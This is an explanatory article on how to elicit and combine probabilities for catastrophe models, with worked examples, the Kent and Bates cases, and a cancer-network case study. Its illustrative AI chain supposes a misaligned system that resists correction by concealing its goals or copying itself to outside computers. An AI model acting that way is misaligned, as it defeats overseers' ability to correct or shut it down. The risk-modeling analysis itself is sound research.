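# Eliciting Probabilities for Catastrophe Models: Generating the Questions and Turning Words Such as "Very Likely" into Numbers

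## What has to be asked, and why the answers often come in words

A catastrophe model describes how a very large harm could come about. It splits the path to that harm into separate events, gives each event a probability, and combines these to calculate the probability of the harm itself. The method comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a reactor safety study that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a disaster in a complex machine from the probabilities of smaller failures. Researchers have since built similar models for pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

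Engineers can often look up how frequently a valve sticks, but someone who models an AI catastrophe mostly has to ask people for their judgment or read what those people have already written. The modeler has to decide which questions to ask and what number to enter when the answer is "very likely".

### One chain of events

Suppose a developer deploys a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. People try to correct it by retraining it or shutting it down, but they fail, and a catastrophe follows. This chain of three events greatly shortens the argument that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines in six premises.

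A diagram of the model shows each event as a point, with an arrow from each point to the next. Each point is a **node**, which represents one uncertain event or quantity. A node is a **parent** of another if its state directly affects the other's probability. Deployment is a parent of failed correction, which is a parent of catastrophe.

An **unconditional probability**, written P(A), is the probability of an event A with no other event in the model assumed. A **conditional probability**, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B, where B specifies that certain other events have or have not happened. The answer to "How likely is it that a developer deploys a misaligned system?" is an unconditional probability. The answer to "If a developer has deployed one, how likely is it that people fail to correct it?" is a conditional probability. An expert can consistently think that deployment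 is improbable and that failure to correct the system after deployment is nearly certain.

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of nodes and arrows in which each node has a probability table. Following the arrows out of a node never leads back to it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network therefore cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. A node's **conditional probability table** lists its probabilities, with one row for each combination of the states of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). A node without parents needs only its unconditional probability.

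*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about turning written arguments on AI risk into networks, illustrates this with a lawn. Rain and a sprinkler are the parents of wet grass, and the table for wet grass has four rows:

| Rain | Sprinkler on | Probability that the grass is wet |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 |
| yes | no | 0.80 |
| no | yes | 0.90 |
| no | no | 0.01 |

A third yes-or-no parent would double the table to eight rows, and each row is a question that somebody has to answer. Once all the tables are full, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor from each node's table:

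P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

### The law of total probability

Conditional answers combine into an unconditional one by the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose the lawn has no sprinkler, and the chance of rain on a given day is 0.2. The grass is wet with probability 0.80 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't (perhaps from dew). Then the probability of wet grass is 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.168. It may be easier to count days. Out of 1,000 days, the grass is wet on 160 of the 200 rainy days and 8 of the 800 dry days, which makes 168 days in total.

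The result is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between 0.01 and 0.80. The probability of wet grass given rain is 0.80, but in the same count of days, 160 of the 168 wet days were rainy, so the probability of rain given wet grass is about 0.95. A common mistake is for an expert asked for one of these probabilities to give the other without noticing.

The law becomes simpler for the AI chain. If the modeller counts only catastrophes that arrive by this route, every branch in which no developer deploys the system, or in which people correct it, contributes zero. The total is the unconditional probability of deployment, times the probability of failed correction given deployment, times the probability of catastrophe given both.

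The later factors have to be conditional. Jackson and colleagues object that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would understate the probability of an attack that needs both.

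Chains like this are common in the study of extinction and civilisational collapse. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes estimates of the risk that influenza research starts a pandemic, calculated by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. Two sets of researchers got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though they applied the same simple model to the same risk.

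### Why someone has to be asked

Beard and colleagues distinguish two notions of probability. A frequency probability summarises how often something has happened in past observations. The other kind, usually called Bayesian or subjective, is a degree of belief that a person should be able to give reasons for and should revise as evidence comes in.

Researchers can estimate the probability of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, up to a point, from how often they have happened, because the geological record holds many of them. They can't do this for human extinction, which has never happened. Even the record of smaller disasters may mislead, because of what researchers call the anthropic shadow. If a past event had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to notice it, so the absence of such events from the record is weak evidence that they are rare.

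The same gap is worse for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes in question have not occurred, that the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented, and that loss of control over an AI system has no historical analogue. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) presents this as a reason to use Bayesian networks, since a modeller can lay out the conditions for an event without any history of such events. This is true of the network's diagram, but the modeller still needs a source for the probabilities in its tables.

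The probabilities usually come from **elicitation**, which means asking a person (or a language model in a person's place) structured questions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating the answers as degrees of belief, which the modeller then updates on new evidence, such as the results of a new test of an AI model. In most sciences, the starting belief hardly matters because enough evidence soon accumulates to outweigh it. There is little evidence about catastrophes, so the starting belief matters far more, as Beard and colleagues observe.

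Elicitation is slow and expensive, it usually takes an experienced facilitator, and experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Jackson and colleagues, who report these problems from a workshop of 22 specialists, regard the growing reliance on elicitation as partly a stopgap while AI tests do not measure what a risk model needs.

### Why the answers come in words

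People often answer in words even when a modeller asks for a number. *Methods to Effectively Communicate Verbal Probability Expressions in Human-AI Teams* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2025) describes a "preference paradox" in which people, including many domain experts, like to receive probabilities as numbers but give them as words. Documents also use words where a modeller needs numbers. For example, AI companies' safety frameworks describe thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues consider this a sound description of the danger but too vague to enforce consistently.

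The classic account of what can go wrong comes from Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled an official estimate from March 1951 about whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. Its key sentence was that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and a board of senior officials had approved it.

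A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of his own board what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, or probabilities of 0.2 to 0.8, although they had all agreed to the same sentence. Kent was more disturbed by the writers' failure to communicate with one another than by their failure to communicate with readers. A suggested revision of the conclusions, dated 2 March and found among the papers for the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), has "a real possibility" in the same place, so the drafters were evidently weighing adjectives, apparently without comparing numbers.

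This is an anecdote that Kent published some thirteen years after the event, and some of the board members may have had no particular odds in mind until he asked. Later researchers ran proper surveys. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, one of the earliest, appeared next to Kent's essay and found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

Kent's remedy was a chart. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to them, then decided that the distinctions were finer than either the evidence or the reader could support. They started again from the numbers and kept five levels:

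| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted to reserve the word for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted it used without an adjective, so "serious possibility" broke his rule.

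Kent's chart has no term for probabilities between 12% and 20%. It lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, but his note to readers puts "unlikely" at about one chance in four. Kent also saw a difficulty that matters a good deal for catastrophes. A 30% chance of something terrible is highly significant, but a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably reassure readers much more than intended.

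Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent suspected that much vague wording, including his own side's, was a way to avoid responsibility for an estimate. But he conceded with regret that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. His campaign did not succeed at the time, though official bodies in several fields now publish broadly similar fixed scales.

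### Translation, coherence and calibration

Kent's story is about **translation**, the step from a verbal phrase to a number or a range of numbers. A translation succeeds if the reader recovers the number that the writer meant. We can check this just by asking both of them, and events in Yugoslavia don't affect the result.

A set of probabilities is **coherent** if it follows the rules of probability. In the example of the lawn without a sprinkler, someone might give rain a probability of 0.2, and wet grass a probability of 0.80 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. These numbers imply that the overall probability of wet grass is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168, so it would be incoherent for the same person to put it at 0.3. Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, because someone who expects rain in the desert nine days out of ten can still be coherent.

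Translating words into numbers badly can make a writer's coherent probabilities look incoherent. Suppose the writer correctly calculates that the probability of wet grass is 0.168 and calls it "unlikely". A reader using Kent's chart enters 0.30, give or take 0.10, and the resulting set of probabilities is incoherent even though the writer made no mistake.

**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 on a hundred different days, it should rain on about twenty of them. A single outcome reveals almost nothing about calibration. For example, the Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, but that is compatible with odds of invasion of either 20 to 80 or 80 to 20.

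Calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which a catastrophe model lacks. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but predictions of apocalypse "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once", as the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked in a line quoted by Beard and colleagues. A frightening estimate may also prompt people to prevent the event, and then its absence is weak evidence that the estimate was too high. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models, which is to help avoid them.

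Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. A modeller can vary an uncertain input, and if the final answer hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. This shows where the model is sensitive to errors, but not whether it is right. An experiment on a single step comes closer to a real check. For example, a trial can measure how much better novice hackers do at a set task with an AI model's help, and the modeller can compare the result with the number in the network. In the three-event chain, people could perhaps test parts of the middle step this way, by trying to correct misaligned systems under controlled conditions. No such trial is available for the last arrow, from failed correction to catastrophe.

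## Formal analysis: from a diagram to a list of questions

The arrows in a Bayesian network determine which probabilities a modeller has to collect, so anyone who has the diagram can write the questions without knowing much about the subject. The procedure is short:

1. List the possible states of every node, and check that no path of arrows leads back to its start.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time. It helps to begin with nodes that have no parents, because an expert then meets each event before any question that assumes it.
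3. List every combination of states that the node's parents can take. A node without parents has just one combination, the empty one.
4. Write one question for each combination: "How likely is this event if its parents are in these states?"

This produces five questions for the chain from deployment to failed correction to catastrophe. The first is how likely a developer is to deploy a misaligned system. The next two are how likely people are to fail to correct such a system if a developer has deployed one, and how likely they are to fail if nobody has. The last two are how likely a catastrophe is if correction has failed, and how likely it is if correction hasn't failed.

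If the modeller counts only catastrophes that arrive by this route, the answers to two of the five questions are zero, so an expert needs to see only the other three. To estimate the total risk from AI, the modeller would also have to ask about catastrophe without failed correction, because catastrophe can happen by other routes.

### How fast the list grows

Each yes/no parent doubles the number of combinations, so a yes/no node with k yes/no parents needs 2^k numbers. Two common shortcuts, noisy-OR and interpolation, need only k + 1:

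| Yes/no parents (k) | Full table (2^k) | With a shortcut (k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 |

Nodes with more than two states require more numbers per row. A node with m states requires m − 1, since the last follows from the rest. For example, suppose a node for the severity of an accident has three states (minor, serious or catastrophic) and three parents with three states each. Its table has 27 rows and requires 54 numbers.

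The diagram still greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Without one, a complete description of twenty yes/no events takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 probabilities. If no event has more than two parents, 80 are enough. This reduction comes entirely from the arrows that the modeller left out. By leaving out an arrow, the modeller claims that one event does not directly affect another. A modeller who does this just to shorten the questionnaire is making the kind of unjustified independence assumption that Jackson and colleagues complain about.

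Carlsmith's argument illustrates a safer way to reduce the number of probabilities needed. If each of its six premises could depend on all the earlier ones, the tables would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 numbers. But the argument reaches its conclusion only if every premise holds, so the modeller can ignore every row in which an earlier premise is false, which leaves six numbers, one per premise.

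### Redundant questions and what they are good for

The modeller can calculate the answers to some questions from the answers to others. If the probability of wet grass given rain is 0.80, the probability of dry grass given rain must be 0.20. The unconditional probability of any node with parents is also redundant, because it follows from the node's table and the probabilities of its parents by the law of total probability. A generator that includes these questions can produce a much longer list than necessary. *AMTAIR*, a program that turns written arguments into networks, generated ten questions about wet grass when four would have been enough.

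A few redundant questions are worth keeping as a coherence check. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 0.2 to deployment, 0.7 to failed correction given deployment, and 0.9 to catastrophe given failed correction. The product is 0.126. If the expert answers 0.13 when asked directly for the probability of catastrophe by this route, the answers agree well enough.

Now suppose the expert misreads the middle question and gives the unconditional probability of failed correction, which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The product falls to about 0.025 because it now counts the probability of deployment twice. The direct answer is still 0.13, about five times as large. Five is one divided by the probability of deployment, so the size of the gap is a fairly strong hint that the expert misread the question this way.

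Usually the cause is less obvious, and the modeller has to show the expert both figures and ask which one to change. The calculated figure isn't necessarily better, since the expert may have been thinking of a route that the diagram omits. The expert also needs to answer the questions separately, because someone who works out the product and repeats it will always pass the check. Even when an expert passes without doing this, the check shows only that the answers are coherent.

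A simpler test doesn't need the parents' probabilities. A node's unconditional probability must lie between the lowest and highest probabilities in its table, as it did for the wet grass. If it doesn't, no probabilities for the parents can make it consistent with the table.

### Asking for fewer numbers

**Noisy-OR** suits an effect that any one of several causes can produce. For each cause, the modeller asks how likely it is to produce the effect by itself. One more question asks how likely the effect is when none of the listed causes is present, which modellers call the leak. A formula then fills every row:

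P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Each cause that is present contributes one factor (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that it produces the effect. The effect is absent only if the leak and every one of these causes fail to produce it.

People might fail to correct a misaligned system because it conceals its goals (p = 0.5), because it has copied itself to outside computers (0.4), or because its developer delays for commercial reasons (0.3). These probabilities are invented, as is the leak of 0.05. If all three causes are present, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.80. With concealment and delay but no copying, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The other six rows of the table can be calculated from the same four numbers.

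The lawn example from the previous section has a full table to test against. The grass is wet with probability 0.80 after rain alone, 0.90 after the sprinkler alone and 0.01 after neither, which is the leak. The first two figures both include the leak, so the modeller has to divide it out once to avoid counting it twice. The predicted probability for rain and sprinkler together is then 1 − (0.20 × 0.10)/0.99 = 0.98, compared with 0.99 in the table.

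The shortcut assumes that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others, so its estimates are badly wrong when causes are harmful only in combination. A gas leak without a spark and a spark without gas are both harmless, so noisy-OR gives the two together almost no chance of an explosion. Such combinations are common in catastrophe models, where a harm often requires both a capability and a failed safeguard. One extra question, about the row in which every cause is present, may reveal the problem.

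**Interpolation** starts from the extreme rows instead. The modeller asks for the probability when every parent is in its most favourable state (low) and when every parent is in its least favourable state (high), then asks how much of the difference each parent accounts for. These weights add up to 1, and the rows in between follow:

P(effect | row) = low + (high − low) × (sum of the weights of the parents in their unfavourable state)

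With a low of 0.05, a high of 0.80 and a weight of 0.5 for concealment, the probability of failed correction with concealment alone is 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.425. This assumes that the amount each parent adds to the probability doesn't depend on the states of the other parents.

The lawn example violates this assumption. Its probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.99, so rain needs a weight of about 0.81 to raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.80 by itself. The sprinkler needs a weight of about 0.91. Together the weights total about 1.7, but they should total 1. A weighted sum can't represent this case because either cause is nearly enough by itself, and the second adds little once the first is present.

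**Maximum entropy** is a rule for filling in probabilities that nobody has supplied. Of all the sets of probabilities compatible with what the modeller knows, it selects the most evenly spread, which is the one with the largest −Σ p log p. If the modeller knows nothing about a yes/no row, the result is 0.5. If the modeller has only a text that describes the event as "more likely than not", the result is also 0.5, at the lower edge of the range the phrase allows.

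Filling a blank with 0.5 assumes that a modeller who doesn't know a probability should treat both outcomes as equally likely. AMTAIR uses this rule and describes its results as conservative, but 0.5 is not conservative for a rare event. The rule also makes the answer depend on how many steps the modeller draws. A chain of three blank steps gives 0.5³ = 0.125. Splitting each step in two makes six blanks and lowers the result to about 0.016, even though the modeller has no new information.

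The maximum-entropy rule can even remove the dependence that an arrow represents. Suppose the modeller knows that it rains on 20% of days and that the grass is wet on 16.8% of days, but doesn't know the probability of wet grass with or without rain. Maximum entropy makes the two events independent, so both rows of the table for wet grass become 0.168. The true values are 0.80 with rain and 0.01 without.

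### What vague answers do to the result

Suppose the experts answer the three remaining questions about the AI chain in words. They call deployment "possible but unlikely", failed correction "likely" and the resulting catastrophe "very likely". For illustration, let the phrases stand for these ranges (researchers get real ones by surveying what people mean):

| Step | Phrase | Low | Midpoint | High |
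|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | possible but unlikely | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Failed correction, given deployment | likely | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe, given failed correction | very likely | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Product | | 0.022 | 0.107 | 0.242 |

The highest product is eleven times the lowest. Nearly all of that spread comes from "possible but unlikely", whose upper end is six times its lower end. The ratio is only about 1.5 for "likely" and 1.2 for "very likely". Because the probabilities are multiplied, the spread of the product depends on these ratios, so a range of a given width adds far more uncertainty when the probability is small. If a follow-up question narrowed the probability of deployment to between 0.15 and 0.20, the highest product would be about 2.4 times the lowest.

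A redundant question can help here too. Suppose the expert who called failed correction "likely" later calls successful correction "possible but unlikely". The later answer implies a probability of failure between 0.70 and 0.95, and combining the two answers narrows it to between 0.70 and 0.85. This works if both ranges match how the expert uses the words. If the ranges didn't overlap, either the expert's answers would be incoherent or the translation from words to numbers would be wrong.

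Multiplying the extremes gives the right outer limits, but it overstates the likely spread if the errors are independent, because a low value for one step is usually combined with a middling or high value for another. The product is 0.022 only if all three true values are at the bottom of their ranges. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the chance that all three fall in the lowest tenth is one in a thousand. Under the same assumption, the product has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.038 and 0.187, a fivefold spread.

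That reassurance doesn't hold if the same translator, whether a person, an official scale or a language model, converted all three phrases and tends to give values that are too high or too low. For the same expert wording, the product is 0.059 if every value is a quarter of the way up its range and 0.168 if every value is three quarters of the way up.

Shared errors compound because they push in the same direction. A translator who makes every probability 10% too high, in relative terms, makes a six-step product 77% too high. Six independent errors of about 10% would typically leave the product off by only about a quarter, because some would raise it and others would lower it. Adding steps or experts doesn't help if every answer goes through the same faulty translation.

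### Four ways to enter uncertainty

The chain allows a direct comparison of what a modeller might enter for a phrase.

| Entered in the model | Result for the chain | What the modeller must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 0.107 | The midpoint represents the phrase |
| Intervals | 0.022 to 0.242 | The true value lies inside each range |
| Uniform distributions, independent errors | 0.038 to 0.187 in nine cases out of ten | Every value in a range is equally likely, and errors don't affect each other |
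| Uniform distributions, one shared error | 0.029 to 0.226 in nine cases out of ten | Every value is equally likely, and all three sit equally far up their ranges |

A point value is easy to use but hides how vague the answers were. Intervals require the fewest assumptions, but they widen quickly as the chain gets longer, and they don't favour any value over another. A distribution gives more information, but somebody has to choose its shape and decide how the errors are related. How the errors are related affects even the average, which rises from 0.107 to about 0.116 with one shared error.

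Non-probabilistic measures record how much evidence there is for and against an event and leave the rest unassigned. In the simplest case, they behave like intervals. If the lower end of each range measured the evidence for a step, and one minus the upper end measured the evidence against it, combining independent evidence across the steps would give the same 0.022 and 0.242. The numbers would mean something different, though, because a range that records what people mean by "likely" contains no evidence about AI.

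All of these formats can express a poor judgment as easily as a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has adequate grounds for such numbers, because extinction through AI is too unlike past events to estimate its probability from a record, and no theory is good enough to deduce it. They accept that history offers qualitative lessons, but deny that this justifies quantitative estimates in policy. Replacing 0.107 with an interval doesn't answer this objection, because the ends of the interval need grounds too.

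### The dispute over averages in "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* turned the choice between a point value and a distribution into a dispute about the size of AI risk. In it, Bates put the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, although most of the people whose judgments went into the calculation thought the risk was much higher. Bates was later among the winners of a 2023 contest for essays on AI run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation.

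Bates asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for the probability of each step in a six-step chain adapted from Carlsmith's. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents' answers were fairly coherent, in that their overall estimates of the risk roughly matched the products of their estimates for the steps. Multiplying the average estimates for each step gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

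The next stage used a method from an analysis of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

The results bunch at the low end because one low probability makes the whole product low, and multiplying by other probabilities can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that result. This part of the argument is correct, and easy to miss if one thinks only about typical answers.

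The trouble starts with combining the 5,000 products into one number. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same products was 9.65%, about six times the headline figure.

If the products describe different worlds that we might live in, the law of total probability implies that we should use the arithmetic mean. The overall risk then can't be 1.6%, because the distribution includes a 5% chance of a world with at least a 50% risk, which alone contributes at least 2.5%.

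Critics made the same point with coins. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be biased to land heads 2% or 98% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is how often you would win over many repetitions of the whole set-up, including the choice of bias. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so anyone who bet at those odds would turn down profitable bets.

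Bates replied that either mean is defensible and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts. This has some merit, because the survey measures disagreement among people, not differences among 5,000 observed worlds. The geometric mean of odds also performed well in some large comparisons of forecasting methods. But if the products are pooled opinions, it is harder to say that we "probably live in a low-risk world", because that treats the products as descriptions of worlds.

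Bates also thinks the argument about means misses the main point, which is that any single number hides the distribution. Suppose your house has a 10% risk of fire each year. If you learn that the risk is 50% for houses wired by one incompetent electrician and 1% for all others, it makes sense to find out who wired yours. In the AI chain, Bates found that the answer to the containment question (whether people could stop an AI trying to gain power) was especially useful for telling low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. The distribution is still useful in this way despite the objection to 1.6%, as long as the answers reflect something people could find out.

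A more damaging objection is that randomly mixing respondents' answers can create combinations that no respondent believes. Suppose one person gives every one of six steps 10% and another gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average product is only about 2.6%, because most of the mixtures combine one person's optimism about some steps with the other's pessimism about the rest.

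This happened to a lesser degree in the actual survey. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing. The geometric mean of odds was about 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. Bates thought the gap was neither clearly small enough to ignore nor clearly large enough to invalidate the approach, but was inclined to accept it when the estimates ranged over orders of magnitude. The gap shows that a respondent's optimism or pessimism tends to carry over from one question to another, much as a translator's habits carry over between phrases. Sampling the answers independently removes this pattern from the data.

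The headline estimate was also sensitive to extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raised the geometric mean of odds to around 7%. Finally, the chain has only one route to catastrophe, so adding uncertain steps can lower the total probability but not raise it, while adding alternative routes would have the opposite effect. Bates acknowledged that the analysis did little to test the model's structure. Averaging the answers in a better way can't account for routes that the diagram leaves out.

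### The case for Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a larger change in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides definitely have no star, so as many as four might have one, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

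Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Without ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and the probability are equal.

The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. In an earlier study of disagreement about AI risk, a group of "concerned" participants put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001. Lohn points out that 0.25 is compatible with [0.25, 0.75, 0], a confident view based on ample evidence, and with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost complete ignorance. The two groups could even have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics held [0.0005, 0.4995,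 0.5]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction.

Lohn constructed these triplets as possibilities, since nobody asked the participants for them. They also depend on the conversion formula, which divides ignorance between the two outcomes in the same proportion as the evidence. Someone who divided it evenly would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 0.5, so a stated 0.25 would have to come from a different triplet.

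When Kent made his chart, he kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, which is close to low Belief with high Plausibility. A translator who turns such a "possible" into a range of probabilities may be adding an estimate that the writer deliberately chose not to give.

Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result of combining their answers also depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, so the modeller needs to know which. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are two standard ways of combining experts' answers. Both multiply the experts' numbers and identify the conflict, the part where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

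| Meaning of the remainder | Dempster: Belief, Plausibility | Yager: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 0.32, 1.00 | 0.32, 1.00 |
| All evidence against catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

Belief runs from 0.03 to 0.32 for experts who gave the same two figures, which is a strong reason to ask what the remainder means. It is also a reason for caution about the method, because the choice of rule can change the answer a lot. Lohn calls the varied and sometimes paradoxical results an important shortcoming. In a well-known paradox, one expert gives 99% to misuse as the cause of a disaster and 1% to an accident, while another gives 99% to war and 1% to an accident. Dempster's rule then gives a combined certainty of 100% for an accident, though both experts thought it very unlikely.

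Lohn also concedes that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and with less practice than they have at giving probabilities. Lohn answers that the main purpose is to think and communicate more clearly, and that accuracy comes second. Lohn therefore recommends a modest change, in which experts are still asked for the probability but are also asked how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

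Asking for Belief and Plausibility instead of a single probability adds almost no work for one headline question about catastrophe. In a full network, each row needs two numbers instead of one, so a yes/no node with six yes/no parents would need 128 answers instead of 64.

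## Case reports: asking experts for hundreds of probabilities

A list of several hundred questions is useful only if experts will answer them. At the Netherlands Cancer Institute, two cancer specialists supplied about 900 probabilities for a Bayesian network about cancer of the oesophagus. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes the method, and *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001) compares the answers with patient records.

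The hospital treated eighty to a hundred of these patients a year under a standard protocol that considered only a few facts about each one. About a quarter of them developed serious complications. A group at Utrecht University wanted to build a network to predict how each treatment would turn out for a particular patient. The full network had more than 70 nodes and needed thousands of probabilities, so the group began with the roughly 40 nodes that describe the tumour and how far it has spread.

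They first looked for existing numbers. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so the hospital's records covered too few patients. The medical literature contained many probabilities, but few that the network needed. For example, a paper might report that 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer smoke, when the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Other papers reported how often a disease causes a symptom but not how often the symptom appears without the disease, which left half the rows of the table empty. The only remaining source was the two doctors.

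### A year of failed attempts

The group started with standard methods from decision analysis. They gave the doctors a horizontal line marked 0, 50 and 100, and asked them to mark on it all the probabilities for one node in one situation. A question about swallowing, for instance, required four marks, for solid food, puréed food, liquids and nothing. The doctors said the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. The questions were in mathematical notation, and the doctors kept mixing up the events on either side of the bar in P(A | B).

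Next the group tried frequencies, which many people find easier than probabilities. They asked the doctors to imagine 100 patients with a certain kind of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquids. But the doctors saw so few such patients that they couldn't picture a hundred of them.

The group also tried gambles, which reveal a probability without asking for a number. The doctor chooses between two lotteries, each with a two-week holiday as the main prize and a chocolate bar as the consolation prize. In one lottery, the doctor wins the holiday if a patient's tumour turns out to be longer than 10 cm. In the other, the doctor wins it with probability p, which the interviewer sets. The interviewer changes p until the doctor has no preference between the lotteries. That value of p is the doctor's probability that the tumour is longer than 10 cm. The doctors found many of the gambles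 hard to imagine or unethical, and each one took too long to repeat thousands of times. After more than a year of trying these methods on and off, the group designed its own.

### Questions written as short texts

In the new method, the group wrote each question in ordinary text. For example, they asked the doctor to consider a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that sticks out from the wall of the oesophagus) less than 5 cm long, and to say how likely it was that the tumour had grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus but no further. They described the condition before asking about the event, so the doctors didn't have to interpret the bar used in probability notation. They asked "how likely" rather than "how many out of 100" and noticed that the descriptions reminded the doctors of particular patients.

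Beside each question was a vertical line with both words and numbers:

| Word on the scale (translated from Dutch) | Number on the scale |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The doctors could mark any point on the line. The group put the words near the numbers but not level with them, so that the doctors wouldn't treat the words as exact translations.

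The group put questions about the same node in the same situation on sheets that the doctors could spread out on a table. The depth of a tumour had four possible values, so it required four questions, whose answers had to add up to 100%. The doctors answered the easiest question first and then divided the rest among the others. In later interviews, they checked and corrected the totals without help.

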